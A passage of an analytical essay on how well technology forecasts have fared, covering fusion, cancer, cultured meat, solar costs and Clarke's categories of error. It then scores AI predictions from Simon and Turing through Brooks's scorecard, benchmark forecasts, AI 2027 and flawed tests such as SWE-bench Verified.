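How badly the hopes of the 1970s failed depends on the measure. Agar and colleagues write that the chemotherapies of that period have barely reduced overall cancer mortality. Writing alone in 2020, Agar is more positive, saying that researchers from 1971 would see vast improvements in today's figures but would be dismayed to find no cure. In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke.

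One of Agar's examples of false hope looks more reasonable in hindsight. In the 1940s the physician Sidney Farber gave leukaemia patients drugs called antifolates and produced unprecedented but temporary remissions. Doctors later combined an antifolate with other drugs, and about nine in ten children with the most common childhood leukaemia now survive for at least five years. People who expected Farber's drugs to end childhood leukaemia within a few years were wrong by decades, but the approach was promising.

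Cancer comes closer to an in-principle limit than the other disappointments do. Agar quotes the physician Siddhartha Mukherjee, who writes that we seemingly can't rid ourselves of cancer without also losing the bodily processes that depend on growth, such as healing and reproduction. If so, people will go on getting cancer as long as their cells divide, though doctors might still be able to cure the cancers that appear. Agar does not treat the barrier as permanent, and hopes that the societies of 2525 will have eliminated the disease.

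### Cultured meat

Producers grow cultured meat from animal cells in tanks. Dullaghan (2021), in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, gathered 273 public predictions about it, mostly from companies in the industry and a handful of researchers. By January 2022, 90 predictions about when the meat would be on the market had come due. Ten were right, and the other 80 were all too optimistic.

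Even some of the ten successes are doubtful. Mark Post, a pioneer of the field, said in 2017 that he was at least three years from selling a product. That counts as correct, although he probably meant that a product would follow soon afterwards. The first sale was in December 2020, when a private club in Singapore served chicken nuggets made of about 70% cultured meat. The producer, Eat Just, lost money on them. The next year, volunteers tried to order the nuggets for Dullaghan's organisation but could not get any.

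Cost seems to be the main obstacle, because the cells need sterile tanks and expensive nutrients. A former cultured-meat scientist who commented on Dullaghan's figures wrote that the core technical problems were much harder than most people knew. Italy banned the sale of cultured meat in 2023, and Florida and Alabama did so in 2024, but these bans came too late to explain the 80 missed dates. American regulators cleared the products of two companies in 2023, but cultured meat is still rare at the end of 2026.

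In 2022, a forecasting panel gave a 9% chance that producers would sell more than 50 million tonnes of cultured meat in 2051, about a seventh of the meat the world now produces. Two of its members put the chance above 40%. According to *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, two outside evaluators think the panel's estimates were probably too low, partly because of the panel's small size and an error in units. They think the outlook has improved since then but remains uncertain.

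### How few of these failures come from an in-principle limit

No law of physics or mathematics clearly blocked any of these technologies. Taylor's car flew, the California laser produced fusion, doctors cure some cancers, and diners in Singapore ate the nuggets. Cost was an obstacle in all four cases, along with legal barriers, lost funding, better substitutes or the difficulty of the problem. A perpetual-motion machine fails for a different reason, because it would have to create energy from nothing. The French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine designs for one, and nobody has built a working machine since.

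Serious forecasters rarely promise things that known physics forbids, so few of their disappointments come from an in-principle limit. The history of failed promises therefore offers little support for the view that artificial minds are impossible. It offers more support for the worry that a practical limit can last a very long time. People have been able to buy or build a flying car for most of a century, for example, but almost no one has done so.

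### Clarke's two errors

In *Profiles of the Future*, Arthur C. Clarke (1962) described two ways experts wrongly declare something impossible. A failure of nerve occurs when somebody has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they point to. A failure of imagination occurs when somebody reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke thought the second error more forgivable and more interesting.

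His example of a failure of nerve is Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer who argued against flying machines. In an October 1903 article, Newcomb compared two machines of the same shape, one twice as long as the other in every dimension. The larger has 2³ = 8 times the weight but only 2² = 4 times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. He concluded that a machine big enough to carry a person was at a serious disadvantage compared with a bird. He had written earlier that overcoming this would probably take some new metal or new force.

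Newcomb's arithmetic was right, but a wing lifts more when it moves faster:

L = ½ρv²SC

Here L is the lift, ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the wing area and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. If every length grows by a factor s, the weight grows as s³ and the wing area as s², so v² must grow as s, which means the speed grows only as √s. A machine ten times as long as a bird must fly about 3.2 times as fast. That takes a light and powerful engine, and petrol engines were quickly becoming lighter. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew on 17 December 1903, eight weeks after Newcomb's article, and their longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds.

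The physicist Lord Kelvin wrote in 1896 that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any kind of flying except ballooning. Clarke says Newcomb and others like him lacked the courage to face facts that pioneers of aeronautics had already published. But the facts were less clear at the time than Clarke suggests. Wilbur Wright, who knew the published work better than almost anyone, told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

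Clarke's examples of a failure of imagination include the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know anything about the chemical composition of the stars. Within half a century of his death, astronomers were identifying the elements in stars with the spectroscope, which splits light into its colours and shows which elements emitted or absorbed it. Comte had assumed that nobody could analyse a substance without a sample of it. This is one of the clearest cases of a wrong "never", because he claimed that the task was impossible, rather than too expensive or too far off.

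### Rutherford and the chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Days later, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how hard it is to forecast technology.

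Rutherford had a good reason for his view. In the experiments he knew, physicists fired particles at atoms, nearly all the particles missed, and each hit caused only one reaction. The particle accelerator therefore used far more energy than the atoms released. In a chain reaction, each reaction causes an average of k more, so a single reaction leads to an average of kⁿ reactions in the nth generation. With k = 0.9, almost nothing is left after 100 generations, but with k = 1.1, there are about 14,000 reactions in the 100th generation. Once k reaches 1, the process keeps itself going, so nobody has to supply a new particle for each reaction.

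Szilard had the right idea but did not know which element would work. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium, and physicists soon showed that this releases more neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's remark and five years after his death. Clarke adds that without the pressure of war it might have taken most of a century. If that is right, people who reasonably expected slow progress were wrong partly because of political events no physicist could have predicted.

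Clarke's examples of wrong denials include a biographer's claim, made about a dozen years after Charles Babbage's death, that his unfinished mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, would doubtless remain for ever a theoretical possibility. Electronic computers appeared in the 1940s. Clarke blames Babbage's failure on machine tools that were not precise enough. But engineers at London's Science Museum later built another of his designs, the calculating machine Difference Engine No. 2, to tolerances that workshops in his day could have met, and it works. So money and support may have mattered more than precision. The British government gave up on Babbage's work in 1842 after the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, called it worthless.

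### The price of solar power

People can also rule out progress through the assumptions they build into computer models. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with the kind of models that guide climate policy. The cost fell by 15% a year, but the average projection was 2.6% and none reached 6%.

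At the average projected rate, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020 (100 × 0.974¹⁰). Even in the model with the fastest projected decline, it would have cost at least $54. If costs fall 15% a year, the same system costs about $20 after ten years.

Many of the models included a floor cost, below which the price could never fall. Way and colleagues found that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below these floors, and they know of no evidence to justify any floor. The modellers used such limits because without them a model may show solar panels being built faster than any society could build them. They also presented their results as projections, not forecasts. But the limits all biased the results towards higher costs and fewer panels.

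A simpler method would have done much better. Wright's law says that cost falls by a fixed proportion each time total production doubles:

cost = a × Q⁻ᵇ

Q is the total amount ever produced, and a and b come from past data. If each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20%, for example, ten doublings cut it by about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Way and colleagues report that a 2010 forecast of the cost of solar power in 2020, made with this law, was far more accurate than the models' projections. The models' error looks like what Clarke called a failure of nerve, since the trend was already visible in the data.

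Forecasters have partly caught up. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) compares about 570 newer scenarios with its own forecast. For solar power, 85% of the scenarios still had costs above the paper's median forecast, and several had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. But most of the gap disappeared once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the scenarios' outdated starting costs. Other forecasts were also too cautious. pv magazine reports that none of the 150 scenarios in another comparison predicted the steep drop in solar prices after 2022, and Woodwell Climate's *Crucial industries could be uncompetitive without renewable power* (2026) notes that the International Energy Agency repeatedly underestimated how much solar power would be installed.

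Solar power is unusual, however. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. The cost of capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive in some cases. A modeller would usually be right to assume that a randomly chosen technology would not get much cheaper. Modellers were wrong to keep assuming this about solar power, which had been getting cheaper for decades.

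Progress can also slow when only part of a technology improves. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the cost of installing and connecting them has not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, installation and connection make up more of the total cost. They therefore expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off near $35, while solar power continues down to about $8. Unlike the old floor costs for solar, this floor is based on past data, though someone could still find a cheaper way to put up a turbine.

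### Inventions that nobody had imagined

In his book Clarke also sorted inventions and discoveries into the expected and the unexpected. His unexpected list includes X-rays, nuclear energy, radio, photography, sound recording and transistors. His expected list includes cars, flying machines, submarines, spaceships, robots, invisibility, telepathy and immortality. People have built all of these expected things except the last three, so imagining a technology in advance did not settle whether people would build it.

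X-rays are perhaps the clearest counterexample to the rule that people always imagine technologies before they exist. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, and doctors could soon see bones inside a living body. Clarke writes that not even the most daring prophet had ever suggested this.

More inventions count as surprises if imagining one requires a more precise description. A defender of the rule could fairly point out that people have told stories about seeing through walls since ancient times. But if a wish that vague counts as imagining an invention, almost nothing could count as unimagined, and the rule would be true whatever engineers did.

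Clarke tests how strange a machine is by asking whether Archimedes or Leonardo da Vinci could have understood it. He thinks they could have understood a diesel engine or a helicopter after some study, because these work by principles they could observe directly, but not a television or a nuclear reactor, which depend on things nobody had yet discovered. Forecasters can foresee the first kind of machine by extending what they know, but they would have to guess at undiscovered facts to foresee the second.

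People can also foresee a device and miss what it will do. In an article from about 1970 on life in 2001, Clarke retells the story of a chief engineer of the British Post Office who saw no use for the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. He adds that critics of the first cars thought they would never be much use because there were no proper roads outside the cities. The critics were right about the roads but did not account for governments being able to build more.

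Clarke also made the opposite mistake. In the same article, he wrote that by 2001 ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist and trained apes could relieve housewives of their chores. He also described a home console with a screen, a keyboard and a camera, on which people would read newspapers from all over the world. He described the home computer well, but expected it too soon, within ten years.

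### What the record leaves out

These stories survive because people remembered them, but Agar and colleagues argue that people forget technological hopes that came to nothing. Schoolchildren learn that the steam engine led to the internal combustion engine, but not what promoters promised along the way. Agar and colleagues compare the public to gamblers playing for a mystery prize, who imagine a Porsche, win a free steak, and soon forget how excited they were about the car.

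This selection effect makes technology's record look better than it is, but nobody has measured by how much. A complete list from the time, such as Kahn and Wiener's, avoids the problem only for hopes that people wrote down.

Memory also distorts the record of scientists' claims that a technology was impossible. People repeat Rutherford's "moonshine" because it turned out to be wrong, while nobody collects the many cases in which a scientist correctly said that a machine wouldn't work. Clarke used examples like Rutherford's to arrive at his well-known law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. To establish this, he would have needed a fair sample of such claims, including the correct ones about perpetual motion. This effect also makes technology's record look better than it is, and its size is also unknown.

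People's impression of a record of predictions can depend on the examples they have in mind. The Harvard Crimson's *The Shape of the Future*, a review of Clarke's book from the early 1960s, found most recent predictions "unaccountably timid" in retrospect. O'Connell, who had waited years for a voice assistant that could hold a conversation, concluded the opposite.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future, suggested another distortion in reply to Dullaghan's figures on cultured meat. He suspects that pessimists seldom publish dates because they think a technology is impossible or irrelevant, or are too unsure of their long timescales to state them. Suppose 100 researchers each have an opinion about when a machine will arrive, and it takes 20 years. Twenty expected it within five years and said so in public, while the other 80 expected it to take 20 years or more and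 said nothing. All the published forecasts would then be far too optimistic, even though most of the researchers expected a long wait.

Sandberg's effect makes people look more optimistic than they are. It weakens the sceptic's claim that people in general expect too much of technology, but it doesn't affect how many technologies eventually arrive. Sandberg made a similar distinction when he wrote that the forecasters of cultured meat had got the speed wrong but perhaps not the outcome. The size of the effect is also unknown, although a researcher could estimate it by asking everyone in a profession to predict dates and following up with those who decline to answer.

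Dullaghan noted in reply that companies have a further reason to publish hopeful dates, because optimism attracts money, staff and attention. Several firms that missed one date also announced another, so a single delayed product can produce many failed forecasts. The 80 misses are good evidence that the industry's dates are unreliable, but they count as only roughly one case when judging whether imagined technologies arrive.

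The timing of a count also affects its result. When Dullaghan first counted, only 84 of the 273 predictions had fallen due, mostly those with the earliest dates. Early dates are more likely to be too hopeful, so an early count makes a group of forecasters look worse than a later one would. The size of this effect is easy to measure by scoring the remaining predictions. Dullaghan expected most of the remaining sales predictions to fall due by 2026.

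Counts of forecasts also leave out inventions that nobody foresaw, such as X-rays, so they understate how much technology has achieved compared with what people imagined. Clarke's two lists give only a rough idea of how much is missing, because he chose the items himself. For a better estimate, researchers could list important inventions without regard to whether anyone had predicted them, then search for an earlier forecast of each.

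## Forecasts about AI scored against results

Researchers have promised thinking machines since the 1950s, and critics have ruled them out for almost as long. Both records can be checked by comparing what people said would or would not happen, by what date and to what standard, with what did happen. Mullins's margin works for dated events here too, so a ten-year forecast is on time if the event came seven to thirteen years later. A dated denial, such as "not before 1978", is correct if the event has not happened by then. A denial without a date can only be proved wrong, because the event could still happen later.

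### Promises of the 1950s

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, published four forecasts in the journal *Operations Research*. They expected all of these within ten years:

1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
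4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs.

None of the four forecasts came true between 1965 and 1971, when they were due. The chess forecast came true in substance in 1997, 39 years after it was made, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In 1996 a program named EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but a person had posed the problem, so whether the program "discovered" anything is debatable. Some listeners in the 1990s mistook pieces by David Cope's software for Bach, but critics never agreed on their merit. Psychologists now use computer models widely but still state most of their theories in words.

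Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not in 1985 and still cannot at the end of 2026.

Alan Turing made a more exact forecast in 1950. He thought that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would imitate a person well enough to fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions.

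Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published a test of this kind in 2025. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when the researchers instructed it to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when they did not. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. GPT-4.5 met Turing's standard with and without the character, but ELIZA did not.

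If success came in 2025, Turing was about 25 years too early, which is outside his 15-year margin. But in 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute chats at the Royal Society in London. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd answers and poor English, and few researchers took the result seriously. Turing's wording doesn't exclude this trick, so anyone scoring his forecast literally would have to call it on time. He was clearly wrong about storage. Meta's Llama 3.1, which judges chose 56% of the time, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times what Turing allowed.

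### What the early doubters got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 report for RAND and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that researchers solved easy versions of a problem and assumed more of the same work would solve the hard version, like someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the Moon. He expected programs to handle tasks with simple formal rules and make some headway on complicated formal ones such as chess. But he thought they could not master tasks such as translating ordinary language or recognising varied and distorted patterns, because people do these with a feel for the situation that nobody can write down as rules.

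Dreyfus was right about the methods of the day. Programmers spent decades trying to write down common sense as facts and rules, and never got a generally intelligent machine out of it. His list of tasks did not survive, since machines now translate and recognise faces routinely. They learned to do so from examples, without anybody writing the rules down, which his argument had hardly considered. (Later he was kinder to neural networks, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do.)

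In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the council that funded British science. He found that no part of the field had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised, and the government then cut its support for the field. He attributed much of this failure to the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, five by each player, means considering 35¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵ lines of play.

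Because of the combinatorial explosion, many programs that had looked good on small problems failed on larger ones. But chess programmers found ways to reduce it. One of these, alpha-beta pruning, skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow, and at best it reduces the search to about 2 × 35⁵ ≈ 10⁸ positions. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second. Programmers in Lighthill's day already had the technique, but they didn't have computers fast enough to make full use of it.

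In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 but lost 4–0 to a program named Deep Thought in 1989, so his forecast was correct, but a forecast that no program would ever beat him would have been wrong. Douglas Hofstadter came close to saying "never" in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue later proved him wrong, since it could beat the best players but couldn't hold a conversation. Hofstadter underestimated chess programs because he thought the game required general intelligence. Many enthusiasts shared this belief, which led them to expect too much to follow from a win.

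### Dates for human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) provides evidence for the joke that AI is always twenty years away. They collected 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI, and over a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found no support for the popular suspicion that forecasters put the date just inside their own lifetimes.

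Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates looked just like everyone else's, and sceptics have often repeated this finding. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering of predictions around twenty years doesn't depend on that comparison.

In recent surveys, AI researchers have moved their forecasts earlier, whereas forecasters who always say "twenty years" would move theirs one year later every year. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047 in the latest large survey, 13 years earlier than in the survey of the year before. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The researchers may simply have been impressed by ChatGPT, and few AGI forecasts have come due, so there is little evidence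 of how accurate such forecasts are. Sarma and colleagues add that the framing of a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of forecasting on general questions) since 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, defines AGI as AI that is better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

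Even careful pollsters can misread such answers. One question asked the panel's members to predict how the panel itself would judge AI progress in 2030, but the institute at first reported their answers as the chances of each scenario. It corrected its report after readers objected (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*).

### Rodney Brooks

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, has done more than any other sceptic to make his views checkable. Brooks (2017) describes "seven deadly sins" of predicting AI, the mistakes behind most bad forecasts. People overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. They imagine future machines with no limits, which makes their claims impossible to refute. They see a machine do one task and assume it can do everything else that a person who does that task can do. They are misled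 by "suitcase words" such as "learn" and "understand", which carry many meanings at once. They extend exponential trends that are about to stop. They picture one astonishing invention in an otherwise unchanged world, as Hollywood does. And they forget how slowly people replace old equipment and habits. Geoffrey Hinton also overlooked this in 2016 when he advised that people stop training radiologists.

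His example of a broken exponential is the iPod. The storage in an iPod costing about $400 doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. The doubling stopped because customers could already carry all their music and few would have paid for more, not because chipmakers had hit a physical limit.

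Some of Brooks's examples have aged worse than his principles. In 2017 he pointed out that a system that could label a photo "people playing Frisbee" could not answer whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Chatbots can now answer that question. He also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That was probably true in 2017, but he used it to show how far machines were from improving AI software, and within nine years they were writing a great deal of it.

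On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated forecasts about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He predicted that some things would happen by a certain year, some no earlier than a certain year, and some not in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* he concludes that the forecasts have held up pretty well, though he was "a little too optimistic". For example, he had expected a conversational agent with long-term memory of its conversations to be in use by 2025, and he judges that none is. His best call was that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers on it. He counts large language models as that thing, but admits that he had no idea what it would be.

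A mid-year review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, scores seven more forecasts early and leaves 19 open. Brooks had said that robots that can help old people in and out of bed, wash them and take them to the toilet would come no earlier than 2028. Nobody has a robot that reliably does even one of these things, so he marks the forecast correct 18 months early. He still expects no robot to seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and he does not expect to live to see one that understands its own existence as a six-year-old does.

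Brooks's record is honest, but it is easier to score well on than it looks. A "no earlier than" forecast is correct if the machine arrives late or never arrives, so he can be far too optimistic about a robot without being marked wrong. He also scores his own forecasts. He keeps a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived but that he thinks fall short of what companies promised, such as driverless taxis with remote human helpers. The distinction is often fair, but it lets him claim a success where another judge might not. He has also loosened a standard against his own interest by agreeing to count those taxis when he scores one of his forecasts.

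Brooks's forecasts have been most accurate on robots and vehicles, where progress depends on hardware, safety and money. His view of human-level intelligence relies more on analogy. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* he compares today's methods to aeroplanes and human-level intelligence to the Moon, which aeroplanes can't reach however much their wings improve. He says he started with the belief and found the analogy afterwards. The analogy explains his view clearly enough, but his success in forecasting delivery robots is little evidence that the view is right.

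### Forecasting test scores

Forecasts of test scores are much easier to check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had helped create several AI tests, commissioned forecasts on four of them from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. One test was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests. The best system then scored 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual score was 50.3%.

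The forecasters also expected 57.1% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and the best system reached about 68%. Progress was slightly faster than forecast on a test of video understanding and slightly slower on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering. The forecasters had given ranges as well as single figures, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of those ranges.

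The size of the MATH error depends partly on luck. Google announced the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had announced the result a day later, the record would have stood at about 7%, and the forecasts would have looked a little too high instead of far too low. But other evidence suggests that the forecasters had misjudged the pace of progress. Steinhardt had paid an experienced forecasting group about $2,500 to predict the score for 2026, and the score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast.

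Some forecasts were more accurate the next year. The MATH record rose to 69.6%, and Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that he had slightly overestimated it and slightly underestimated MMLU. The crowd forecasts on the site Metaculus were about as accurate as his, but Hypermind's forecasters were far off on MMLU again. Steinhardt thinks experts forecast better when they have to write down numbers. In the first year, he had judged them by what they said in hallway conversations.

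The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. For three other tests, superforecasters had put the chance of AI systems reaching the scores they did at 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts had put it at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

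The four results were not independent, because better language models improved all four scores at once. In effect, both groups made one large mistake about language models, and the superforecasters made it more confidently. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' combined probability would have been 0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201, or about 1 in 32,000, compared with about 1 in 500 for the experts.

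Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, but it actually cost $7.50, and they expected at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as actually was. Most individuals were less accurate than a formula that extended the existing trend. Those who did best on the short-term questions did not share any particular view of the long-term dangers, so an accurate forecast about the Olympiad is weak evidence that someone's forecast for the end of the century is right.

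Forecasts have remained cautious. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming-contest problems, the median forecast was 14%, and the best system reached 33%. But the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

People who follow AI closely have come nearer the mark. Early in 2025 a project named AI Digest asked 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, to predict the year's results. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI, compares the median forecasts with what happened:

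| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

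These forecasters were more willing than almost anyone to expect fast progress, yet they still underestimated it more often than not. Some assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish alarming cybersecurity scores.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, is the best-known recent forecast of very fast progress. In its month-by-month story, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and then speeds up AI research. When the group compared the story with events, it estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. In a later comparison, its estimate was about 75%.

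At a steady 65% of the predicted pace, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman programmer would become about 35, and the programmer would arrive in March 2028. At 75%, it would arrive in November 2027. Mullins's margin allows a delay of about seven months, until October 2027, so even at 75% the forecast would narrowly miss. But the pace need not be steady, since the story depends on AI accelerating its own development. The group also moved its own dates later after publication. During 2025 Kokotajlo moved his to around 2030, and the model the group published that December put the full automation of coding several years later than its earlier forecasts had. In 2026 the group moved its dates earlier, and in August its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made them slightly earlier still.

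Forecasters on Metaculus have moved the date for "weakly general AI" later since 2025, and by late July 2026 the median was August 2028. The question requires a single system that can do well on a Turing-style test and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. Some of the shift to later dates may reflect the question's wording, because developers have little reason to build or test one system for that combination of tasks. Over a longer period, however, Metaculus dates have moved much earlier.

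Individual enthusiasts have made larger errors. One, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, predicted that an AI would score 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. The best score was 37.2%.

Overall success rates can mislead when forecasters choose their own questions. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. This suggests that his confidence was justified, since someone who is 95% sure of each of 17 claims should get about 16 right, but it doesn't show that the claims were hard to get right. One of his predictions for 2026 was that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, and a forecaster who repeats a claim like that every year will be right each time until AGI is close. The State of AI Report, an annual review that tries to predict specific events and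 thresholds, grades 33 of its 69 forecasts since 2018 as correct, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that one forecaster began scoring her predictions for the year early because events had outpaced them. In January she forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete half the time, and by early March that forecast looked clearly too conservative. She also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By summer she thought that prediction had failed, but on a closer look the case was ambiguous.

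### High scores and faulty tests

Scores have recently risen fastest on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. The best system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch said the test could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

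Epoch corrected the set because it found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the failures in 2025 may have been right answers marked wrong. Dropping seven of the 50 problems could have raised the score only slightly, since two or three correct answers would be at most 7% of the remaining 43. The forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 matched the result almost exactly, but that result came from the test before Epoch corrected it. Another complaint is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems.

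Faults in SWE-bench Verified may explain the one score in the AI Digest survey that forecasters overestimated. The test asks a model to fix 500 real problems from software projects and checks its repairs automatically. In an article, Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had stopped near 81%, and doubted that bad questions were the cause because it put the error rate at 5 to 10%. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had checks that reject some correct repairs.

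A model that solved every problem except those with faulty checks would score about 84% (418 out of 500). It could score higher only by passing faulty checks through luck or memory, and OpenAI found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. The test therefore understated what models could do, but also gave them credit for memorized answers. The forecast of 88% was too high for the score, though it may have been closer to the models' underlying ability.

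The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is about the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, what it can keep in memory and how it acts. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all its puzzle environments and no leading model scored above about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On a single day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% when it used features OpenAI had designed to manage its working memory. OpenAI says that Astra has exhausted the test, while ARC Prize, which runs it, treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

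The higher score is more useful for judging what a customer could get from the whole product, but comparing models requires using the same harness for all of them. A forecast that AI would pass 90% by the end of 2026 would already be right by the higher score but not yet by the lower one, so it would have to name the harness. The dispute matters less for anyone who expected AI to keep failing at these puzzles, because even the lower score is more than 100 times the score in March.

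### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can sometimes pass an exam by remembering answers from its training data, but it cannot remember a proof that did not exist when its developers collected that data. To solve a problem that nobody had solved by then, it has to produce at least one new step or one new combination of known steps. It can still rely heavily on published methods, as mathematicians do.

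It is hard to be sure that a problem listed as open is unsolved. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that the site listed as open. Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in existing papers, which was useful, but testing AI on open problems is supposed to rule out that kind of recall.

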